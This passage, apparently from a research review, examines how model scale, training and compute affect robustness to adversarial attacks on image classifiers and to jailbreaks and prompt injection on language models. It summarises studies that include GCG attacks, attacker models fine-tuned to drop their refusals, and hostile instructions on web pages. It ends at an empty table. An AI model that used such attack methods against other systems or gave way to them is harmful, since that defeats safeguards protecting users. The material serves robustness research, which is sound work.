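The calculation also treats each model's attack success rate as exact, though it can depend heavily on the set-up. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven open models with three attacks. They kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The new prompts gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and had nothing to do with safety. One of them raised an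 attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat from 2% to 58%. The success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than in the default set-up. Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any of the prompts.

Four of those seven models are among the 26 chat models in the preprint. The preprint used different attacks, so the numbers do not carry over to it, but swings of this size could easily change which model ranks as safer. If the swings affected models at random, they would tend to make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If they affected some developers' models more than others, they could move the measured correlation in either direction.

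### Transfer GCG and direct PGD

Ren and colleagues call GCG the direct analogue in language of PGD in images. The two algorithms do have a lot in common, since both use a network's gradients to search for an input that makes it fail. GCG, as Mazeika and colleagues set it out, lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}}=-\log f_\theta(t\mid x)$$

where f_θ(t | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the attacker's target text t after the input x. Text comes in separate tokens, so GCG cannot nudge an input by a small amount as PGD does with a pixel. It uses the gradients to guide a search among possible replacements.

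The analogy between PGD and GCG does not extend to how Ren and colleagues used them. They ran PGD with each classifier's own parameters, but they gave every chat model the same GCG transfer inputs, generated beforehand using other models' parameters. HarmBench lists the direct and transfer forms of GCG as separate attacks.

Computing time is a plausible reason for using ready-made inputs. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one direct GCG input for a small model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, producing one input for each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours would take more than five days on one A100.

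Attacks vary widely in how well they carry over to new models. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 13 attacks, not including GCG, on four source models and reused them on three others. They divided each attack's success rate on the new model by its success rate on the source. The average ratio ranged from 0.14 to 2.62 across attacks and was above 1 for three of them. Xu and colleagues think a ratio above 1 is likely when the source model is safer than the target, because an input that narrowly fails on a well-defended model may work on a weaker one.

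The −28.4% for GCG is therefore the correlation between capability and resistance to one batch of transferred inputs. Running GCG directly on all 26 models could give a figure closer to zero or further from it, and the transfer result does not indicate which. There is no firm basis for comparing the −28.4% with the preprint's −41.8% for PGD, although the two figures appear to show agreement between vision and language.

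### Model size and model family

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from HarmBench's results that training data and methods affect robustness far more than model size does. They compared models of different sizes within six families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, using four kinds of attack. They found large differences in robustness between families but no correlation between size and robustness within a family, contrary to earlier work suggesting that larger models would be harder to attack.

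Copyright was an exception. The largest models reproduced protected text more often, probably because smaller ones could not recall it.

Mazeika and colleagues also showed that training can change a model's robustness without changing its size. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, against GCG inputs that they kept updating as the model learned. Direct GCG attacks then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. This one change in training had a far larger effect on direct GCG attacks than the near doubling in size between the two Llama models. The protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, including TAP. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the new model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version.

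Capability and safety can be negatively correlated across all 26 chat models even if they are uncorrelated within each model family. Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat had the lowest average attack success rates in HarmBench. Their capability scores in the preprint are −1.86 and −0.78, below the average of zero. Mistral 7B Instruct is about as large as the smaller Llama but has a capability score of 0.72. Xu and colleagues, who list a system prompt as Mistral's only safety method, found that it had the highest average attack success rate of the ten models they tested. A sample with several pairs like this would show a negative correlation even if capability had no effect on safety, because some developers put more into refusal training than others. The 26 models come from a handful of developers, so a correlation across them can't separate the effect of capability from differences in refusal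 training. Experiments that vary model size while keeping the training method fixed are better suited to that.

### Newer models

Xu and colleagues included larger and more recent models in their experiments. They ran all 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using requests from HarmBench. The table lists the models by average attack success rate, with the most robust at the top.

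| Model | Year | Weights | Average success rate | Lowest and highest for a single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2024 | Closed | 16.8% | 0% and 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Closed | 23.2% | 1% and 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Closed | 23.6% | 0% and 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | Closed | 35.1% | 0% and 73% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2024 | Open | 41.6% | 11% and 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2024 | Open | 56.6% | 14% and 96% |
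| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | Closed | 59.2% | 9.5% and 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Open | 61.6% | 21% and 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | Open | 61.8% | 10% and 95% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 2023 | Open | 61.9% | 23% and 91% |

Xu and colleagues do not correlate these results with capability, but a rough estimate is possible. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three small open models are clearly less capable than the other six. The average attack success rate is 54.8% for these four models and 37.0% for the more capable six, which also have the lower average on 12 of the 13 attacks. Ranking capability only by which group a model belongs to gives a Spearman correlation of about +0.43 with the attack failure rate. The preprint's correlation has the opposite sign. With only ten models, though, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

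The correlation is also positive only because of the closed models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are many times larger than the small open models in the table and far more capable, yet attacks succeeded on them about as often as on Mistral 7B. The four most robust models are all closed, and their developers offer them only through an online interface. Xu and colleagues list guardrails among the safety methods for three of them, so the figures may reflect protections around the model as well as its training.

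Xu and colleagues hypothesise that the progress comes from training models to reason about safety rules before they answer, extensive testing by hired or in-house attackers, and several layers of defence. The clearest example of the training they describe is o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before replying. It had the lowest average in the table, but one attack still succeeded on it 68.5% of the time.

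Another possible explanation is that developers had trained the newer models on HarmBench, which had been public since early 2024. Xu and colleagues tested this with two further experiments and concluded that exposure to the benchmark could not explain all of the improvement.

Any correlation would also depend on the attack used. One attack that adapts to the target's output probabilities succeeded on more than 90% of requests against all four less capable models and on 5% or fewer against the four most robust models. But it also succeeded on 99% against DeepSeek-V3 and 95% against Qwen3-235B. For two other attacks, the average success rates against the more and less capable groups differ by about one percentage point, so testing with either one alone would have shown almost no relation with capability.

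By 2025, some of the more capable language models were much harder to jailbreak than their predecessors, but others were not, so the negative correlation in the preprint does not establish a general rule about language models. Ten models, none newer than 2025, are too few to show whether the correlation has become positive across language models in general.

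## Experiments that scale up image classifiers

In scaling experiments, researchers vary network size, the number of training images or the amount of computation, while keeping the attack and most of the training method fixed. The results depend heavily on whether the networks were adversarially trained.

### Larger classifiers without adversarial training

Larger vision models are more robust to altered images when the alterations aren't optimised against them. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models, mostly without adversarial training, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image it had first classified correctly. This rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points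 for each tenfold increase in training images. Larger models usually have more training data, so the two effects overlap. When they fitted both effects together, the rate fell by 12.5 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 0.46 points for each tenfold increase in training images.

The 36 models differ in design and training method as well as scale, so the result is still partly a correlation across existing models. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is within the DINOv2 family, whose four sizes all use the same 142 million curated images. The largest had the lowest failure rate of all 36 models, 10.3%, and the second largest was close behind. Two models from another family nearly matched the largest but used about 155 times as much data.

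These alterations included random colour shifts, geometric masks, image corruptions and artistic versions of the same objects. None used the target's gradients, so the test is more like ImageNet-A than like PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the trends would hold under gradient-based attacks.

Stronger attacks reduce the performance of undefended models to nearly zero. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench to zero, and training on web-scale data doesn't prevent a similar drop. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attacked the images given to a language model that used CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, for its visual input. In the harder of two tests with a perturbation budget of 8/255, three of four scores fell to zero and the fourth fell from 100.34 to 1.09,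 while image encoders with large-scale adversarial training kept scores between 21 and 42. In the easier test at the same budget, CLIP's scores were between 5 and 26, so a weak attack would have made it look partly robust.

These results are for single models and don't form a scaling curve. Once accuracy under attack is zero, a small benefit from size would be invisible, though it might show at a smaller perturbation budget. Su and colleagues did find that deeper networks were slightly more robust than shallower ones in the same family. But such gains may not hold against stronger attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that widening a network made it resist gradient-based attacks more often but gave no protection against a stronger attack devised by Carlini and Wagner. The paper concluded that capacity alone brings no real robustness.

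### Network capacity in early adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues had already found that adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training. When they trained small networks against PGD attacks, some failed to learn anything useful, while others gained some robustness but lost accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier that must give the same answer for every perturbation of an image within the budget needs a more complicated boundary between categories, which a small network may be unable to represent.

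The experiments varied network capacity by widening the layers, up to ten times as wide in one set of networks. Wider networks were less vulnerable to transfer attacks because their gradients had less in common with those of the network used to build the attack. But extra capacity did not make up for a weak training attack. Networks trained against FGSM, a one-step attack, overfitted to the examples it produced.

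### How much robustness compute buys on CIFAR-10

Later studies measured how fast robustness grows with scale. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the network saw a million synthetic images. They then divided the runs into 19 bands by training compute, took the most robust network in each band and fitted

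$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86\times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

where FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used in training. Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. For a network at 60%, roughly the best they obtained, that is a gain of 1.4 percentage points. The exponent is so small that rounding matters: any value from 0.005 to 0.015 would round to 0.01, which gives a gain of anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points.

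The fit has other weaknesses, most of which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only two orders of magnitude of compute and has no confidence intervals. They also could not reproduce one of the published results they built on, getting 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%. The larger networks may have run short of data, since they had at most a million synthetic images. Runs with synthetic images did benefit more from scale than runs without them.

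Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, gave their networks far more data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, with almost no repeats. Seven image generators supplied datasets of different quality. Every network had the same kind of adversarial training, with ten PGD steps at 8/255, which makes each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. The resulting law is

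$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. B′ and E′ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

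The effect of a tenfold rise in compute follows from the constants that Bartoldson and colleagues publish. For their best generator, A is 6.69, α is 0.24, β is 0.23, B′ works out at about 7.53 and E′ at about 0.561. Training costs about 7,822 × N × D operations. The most efficient way to spend a larger budget is to increase N and D at nearly the same rate, and the part of the loss that scale can remove then shrinks in proportion to

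$$\text{FLOPs}^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\approx \text{FLOPs}^{-0.117}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 24%. At 10²¹ operations, the best choice is about 200 million parameters and 640 million images, and the loss is 0.561 + 0.139 = 0.700. At 10²² operations, the loss is 0.561 + 0.106 = 0.667. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a linear formula, 125.75% minus 74.96 percentage points per unit of loss, which gives the following predictions.

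| Training compute (operations) | Predicted robust accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 70.0% | – |
| 10²¹ | 73.3% | 3.2 points |
| 10²² | 75.7% | 2.5 points |
| 10²³ | 77.6% | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | – |

These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, which gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack. The published constants are rounded, so the gains are more reliable than the accuracies themselves. The gains are larger than the 1.4 points from the other law, probably because these networks had new images to learn from as they grew.

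The same law explains why making a network bigger can waste compute. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. They used the same amount of compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher.

Clean accuracy rises too, though by fewer points. The largest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained, with more compute than that smaller network, reached 73.71% robust accuracy, up 2.12 points, and 93.68% clean accuracy, up 0.57. But clean accuracy had much less room to rise. The larger network made 8% fewer errors on clean images and 7% fewer under attack, so by that measure the two accuracies improved about equally.

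Debenedetti and colleagues make a different comparison when they argue that compute helps ordinary training much more than adversarial training. They compare robust accuracy with the accuracy of networks trained without adversarial training, and they rely on earlier work for the results on ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifiers are already close to 100% accuracy, so more compute can hardly improve them.

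### The predicted ceiling and human performance

Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling law that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% if synthetic images were as good as real ones. They estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top GPUs of the time.

Predictions this far out depend on the formula used to fit the data. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three, which predicted losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 for one generator at 10²⁵ operations. Under the straight-line conversion, these losses correspond to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic formula is a plain power law, with no term for loss that scale cannot remove. The other two include such a term, so the ceiling is partly an assumption built into them.

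A small experiment with people provides separate evidence for a ceiling. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of those images and later the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered ones. If they had also correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%.

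Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images, about 7% of the test set, invalid because the picture no longer fitted its label. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look like a different object, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. An attack at 8/255 can therefore make an image's label incorrect, and the benchmark marks a classifier wrong for giving a reasonable answer on the invalid images. Without them, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%.

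The predicted ceiling may match the human score so closely partly by luck. The attack targeted this network, and images built to fool another one might be easier or harder for people. Three colleagues are also a very small sample. The invalid images are better evidence than the match because anyone can look at them, and they make 100% robust accuracy the wrong target for this test.

### Scaling on ImageNet

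Scale has brought larger gains on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made large runs practical by splitting training into two stages. The network first trains for a long time on shrunken images against a one- or two-step attack, then briefly on full-size images against a three-step attack. In a trial with a small network, shrinking the images in the first stage cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

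For web images, which have captions but no category labels, Wang and colleagues trained the network to match each attacked image to its caption, using a fixed text encoder. The table shows their runs. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Training images | Compute, relative to the first run | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
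|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 1 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 3.4 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 11.4 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | 13 million added | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million added, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 13 million added, longer training | 12.6 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million added, longer training | 17.6 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
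| ViT-H | 1.3 billion added, longer training | 53.2 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With training on ImageNet alone, enlarging the network stopped improving robust accuracy after ViT-L. Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L raised robust accuracy by 2.0 points, but moving from ViT-L to ViT-H lowered it by 0.2, even though clean accuracy rose by another 1.7. Adding 13 million images and training longer raised ViT-H's robust accuracy by 5.7 points with only slightly more compute. More varied images helped even without longer training. ViT-L gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy from the 13 million extra images while seeing the same total number of examples.

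From the first run to the last, compute rose 53-fold, robust accuracy rose 15.2 points and clean accuracy rose 9.9 points. That is about 9 and 6 points per tenfold increase in compute. The gain in robust accuracy is much larger than the 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, but the two are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet perturbation budget is 4/255 and the runs changed the source of the images as well as their number. As on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy loses its advantage when gains are measured by the share of errors removed. The last run made 32% fewer errors under attack and 37% fewer clean errors than the first.

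The Spearman correlation between clean and robust accuracy across these eight runs is +0.93, close to the +0.91 on the ImageNet leaderboard. One research group chose nearly all of the training details, so differences between laboratories or years of publication cannot explain the correlation. Some details varied between runs, including image size and the number of attack steps in the first stage.

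Robust accuracy can also rise while clean accuracy stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained two networks that needed even more compute, ViT-H and the billion-parameter ViT-g. Both reached a clean accuracy of 83.9%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.8% for ViT-H and 71.0% for ViT-g.

### Larger budgets and other kinds of attack

Robustness at the perturbation size used in training carries over only partly to larger perturbations. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 16/255. With one training method, a WideResNet-34-10 has a robust accuracy of 56.17% at 8/255 and 23.11% at 16/255. A ResNet-18, a much smaller network, has 49.87% and 19.23%, so the larger network's lead shrinks from 6.3 points to 3.9. The paper's own training method, designed for large perturbations, raises the ResNet-18 to 22.05% at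 16/255, which is most of the gain from using the larger network.

Robustness to kinds of attack not used in training has improved a great deal with scale. Wang and colleagues test networks trained only against L∞ changes on L2 changes and on L1 changes (which limit the sum of all the pixel changes). The ConvNeXt networks in the table come from Singh and colleagues.

| Network | L∞ (training attack) | L2 | L1 |
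|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L, larger test images | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| ViT-g | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Image size accounts for some of the difference. Testing ConvNeXt-L on images 336 pixels wide instead of 224 raised its L1 accuracy by 11.6 points, probably because the same total change was spread over more than twice as many pixels. The two ViTs also finished their training at 336 pixels, so the third row is the fair comparison. ViT-g beats that row by 14.2 points on L2 and 12.9 points on L1, slightly more than its gain on the attack used in its training. The smaller increase in model size from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L shows no such benefit, though ConvNeXt-L also had a shorter training run.

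Training a classifier on an attack does not protect it against every variation of that attack. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet-50s on images covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks handled masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but failed on masks in new colours.

### Where the records stand

The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack is 71.54%. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached it in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* by scaling up both the networks and the number of synthetic images. That is only half a point above Wang and colleagues' 2024 result, but both are far above the 59.68% of the leading entry on RobustBench's ImageNet list.

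The records on the small-image datasets are older. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% still led the CIFAR-10 list, and a network from 2023 led the CIFAR-100 list with 42.66%. This fits the prediction that further gains on CIFAR-10 would be slow and take a lot of compute, but researchers may also have moved on to larger datasets. The CIFAR-10 law is also uncertain because Pan and colleagues found similarities between the synthetic and test images, which could inflate the measured benefit of more data.

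### Scale and the training objective

Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer when an attacker alters the pixels, and a larger network with more data can reduce that penalty further. Ordinary training includes no such penalty. This would explain why scale raised robust accuracy in the runs of Wang and colleagues, while CLIP lost nearly all its accuracy under a strong attack despite its web-scale training data.

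Giving a model more computation while it answers seems to have similar effects to scaling it up. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found, mostly in smaller models that process both images and text, that this extra computation can improve results on clean inputs without improving them under attack. It made models much more robust when training had already prepared them to resist attacks. Scaling up an image classifier should therefore improve its accuracy on clean inputs, but it should provide little protection against optimised attacks unless the developer already trains against them.

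## Experiments that scale up language models and their attackers

The correlations across chat models mix the effects of size, training method and developer. Some experiments separate these effects by varying one factor at a time: the target's size, the attacker's ability, the time a model spends reasoning or its safety training.

### Larger models without robustness training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest experiment on model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacking models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The Qwen2.5 models they used have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and are much more capable, but their developers have published less about their training.

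In most of the tests, the models classified text, deciding for example whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive or which of two chatbot replies was less harmful. Each question had a correct answer, as in image classification, and even the smallest models did well on most of the tasks. The attack success rate is the share of a model's correctly classified examples that it gets wrong after the attacker alters them. Mistakes on unaltered examples don't count, so a larger model does not look more robust just because it is more accurate.

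Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text. One tried random strings until one worked, GCG used the model's gradients to choose tokens, and BEAST built the string token by token, keeping the most promising versions. Howe and colleagues ran GCG directly on every model and separately for every example, so these results don't have the problem of the transferred GCG inputs in *Safetywashing*.

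Larger Pythia models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmful replies but not on spam.

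The result was more consistent for refusals. Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, and each larger model was more robust than the one before. They think this is because the chat versions had already had safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. The test counts only requests that a model refused before the attack, and the smallest model refused 56% of the harmful requests while the largest refused 98%. The smallest model probably refused the most obviously harmful ones, so counting only refused requests is more likely to hide the advantage of size than to create it.

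A newer study of the Qwen2.5 chat models, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), measured how much computation an attacker needs. Attacks required more computation as model size rose from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the increase varied by type of attack and did not always bring an equal gain in robustness. Part of the increase arises because each query to a larger model takes more computation. Howe and colleagues found that larger Pythia models also took more attack steps to break, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers.

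More computation for the attacker had a much steadier effect than more parameters for the target. Howe and colleagues fitted

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

where ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the attacker's computation. The odds of success, ρ/(1−ρ), are therefore proportional to κ^a. If a were 1, doubling the computation would double the odds. When success is rare, that nearly doubles the success rate too. A model's measured robustness therefore depends on when the tester stops.

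### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers to resist GCG. In each round, they attacked some of the training texts, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some altered and some clean. The attack ran longer in later rounds. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classifiers, where adversarial training usually lowers it.

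Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation because each example takes more to process. Large models that were more robust at the start of training kept their lead but did not extend it, because small models improved in proportion.

Size helped more when the attack differed somewhat from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained the models against strings at the end of the text, then moved the string to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the string came at the start of the text, training did not reliably protect models of any size. Training against random strings, by contrast, lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but did much less for large ones.

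An older experiment also found that the effect of size depends on training. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people try to get harmful output from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They compared four types of model at these sizes:

- a plain language model
- a model with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that used rejection sampling, which means generating several replies and discarding those that score badly
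- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer.

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. Size made little difference within each of the other three types, though some types may have been easier to attack than others. Three sizes are too few to measure these trends precisely.

These results are a weaker version of the pattern in image models, where scale helps mainly when training penalises failure under attack. Size alone has an inconsistent effect on language models' robustness, and safety training makes the benefit more regular. But adversarial training seems to give larger language models only a modest extra advantage, mostly against attacks similar to those used in training. An image attacker limited to a perturbation budget has fewer ways to depart from the training attacks than someone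 who can rewrite a whole prompt.

### The compute race between attacker and defender

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. For each model size, they measured how much computation the defender had spent on adversarial training, D, and how much the attacker then needed for a 2% success rate, A. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is roughly a straight line with slope s, so

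$$A\propto D^{\,s}$$

The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the training would increase the computation an attacker needs by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their computation would then succeed more often than before.

The comparison becomes more favourable to the defender as models grow, because the whole line shifts towards higher attack compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it, but this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, as it usually does outside a laboratory.

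The two amounts of compute are not directly comparable either, because the defender trains the model once, while A is the compute used to attack a single input. A developer with many users could spread the training compute over all of them, but an attacker may need only one success. Howe and colleagues add that more efficient ways of generating training attacks exist and could change the slope.

### More capable attackers

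GCG's strength depends on computation, but many jailbreaks depend on the skill of whoever writes the prompt. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by using language models as attackers, testing more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The four attacks resembled what a person might try. Two repeatedly rewrote a prompt based on the target's replies, one used persuasion, and one led up to the request over a conversation.

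Models with safety training usually refuse to help attack other models, so Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their refusals. They ran these attackers against 29 targets on 50 HarmBench behaviours, allowing up to 25 attempts per behaviour for each attack. For each attacker-target pair, they used the success rate of the best attack.

They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. To relate it to attack success, they converted both to logits, where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). With a as the attacker's score and t as the target's, the capability gap is

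$$\delta=\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t)$$

and the median fit across targets is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{attack success rate})=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

If the attacker scores 0.898, the figure Panfilov and colleagues assume for a human, and the target scores 0.95, their logits are 2.18 and 2.94, a gap of −0.77. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.12, which converts back to a success rate of about 11%. The table applies the formula to other pairs of scores. The strongest attacker in the experiment scored 0.62.

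| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.45 | +0.69 | 60% |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 5% |
| 0.898 | 0.85 | +0.44 | 49% |
| 0.898 | 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |

The evidence for the attacker's side of the formula is stronger than for the target's. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target, using all the attackers they had run against it. Rearranging the formula shows what each line can measure:

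$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{attack success rate})=k\,\mathrm{logit}(a)+\left[\,b-k\,\mathrm{logit}(t)\,\right]$$

For any one target, the part in brackets is constant. The slope k therefore measures how success changes with a better attacker, while the target's capability and safety training affect only the height of the line. Separating their effects requires comparing different targets, which has the same problem as the correlations across existing models.

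The three Llama 2 chat models and Llama 3 8B were far more robust than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, which for Llama 3 8B seems to have included adversarial training. They excluded these four models when they calculated the median line. Across the other 25 targets, the highest success rate any attacker achieved against each target fell as the target's capability rose, and the fitted curve accounted for 83% of the variation.

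*Safetywashing* reports the opposite pattern, although Panfilov and colleagues describe the two results as consistent. Both papers report a negative correlation, but Ren and colleagues correlate capability with the attack failure rate, so their negative correlation means that more capable models were easier to jailbreak. The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues include the robust but less capable Llama 2 models, while Panfilov and colleagues exclude them and include newer models, among them closed reasoning models. Panfilov and colleagues also use attacks that adapt to each target, unlike those in *Safetywashing*.

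Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84. Scores on the social-science questions predicted success better than scores on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion and psychological insight may matter, though scores in all subjects rise together, which makes it hard to isolate one skill. Some of the weakest attackers also failed because they could not put their prompts in the required format, which counted as a failed attempt.

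The formula also predicts that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. That forecast depends on people continuing to use methods like those in the experiment. People can reuse a trick they learned on one request, and they are not limited to 25 attempts. Stronger attacks also shifted the curve and still worked against more capable targets. When Panfilov and colleagues switched to another set of harmful requests, success rates rose for every attacker. The trend had the same direction on both sets, but the percentages depend on the requests and attacks. The time experts need to break deployed systems is a more direct test of the forecast.

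### More time to reason

A reasoning model can use more computation to produce an answer without any change to its parameters. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of computation used by two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and by a version of o1 that accepts images. They did not adversarially train the models against the attacks they tested.

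| Test | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with attacker's text that the model should ignore | Attack success usually fell towards zero |
| Hostile instructions on a web page | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| Inputs optimised with the model's gradients | Attack success usually fell, but strong attacks still worked |
| A fixed collection of 35 jailbreaks | Robustness rose almost steadily |
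| Harmful requests rewritten by an adaptive attacker | Little evidence of any benefit |
| Altered images | Accuracy rose, but many attacks still worked |

The jailbreak results depend on whether the attack can adapt. More reasoning by the target model helped against a fixed set of jailbreaks, but an attacking language model that could revise its prompts after each failure soon succeeded at every level of reasoning.

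Zaremba and colleagues attribute the flat result more to ambiguity in the rules than to a lack of robustness. The adaptive attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request and asked a general question on the same subject. Answering that question might be within the rules, but the grader compared the answer with the original request and could count it as a successful attack. If this explanation is right, the flat result is partly a measurement problem. But the attacker still got relevant information, which matters if that information is dangerous regardless of the stated purpose. In the arithmetic and web-page tests, where the instructions were clear, more reasoning helped the model follow them.

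Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They worked until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
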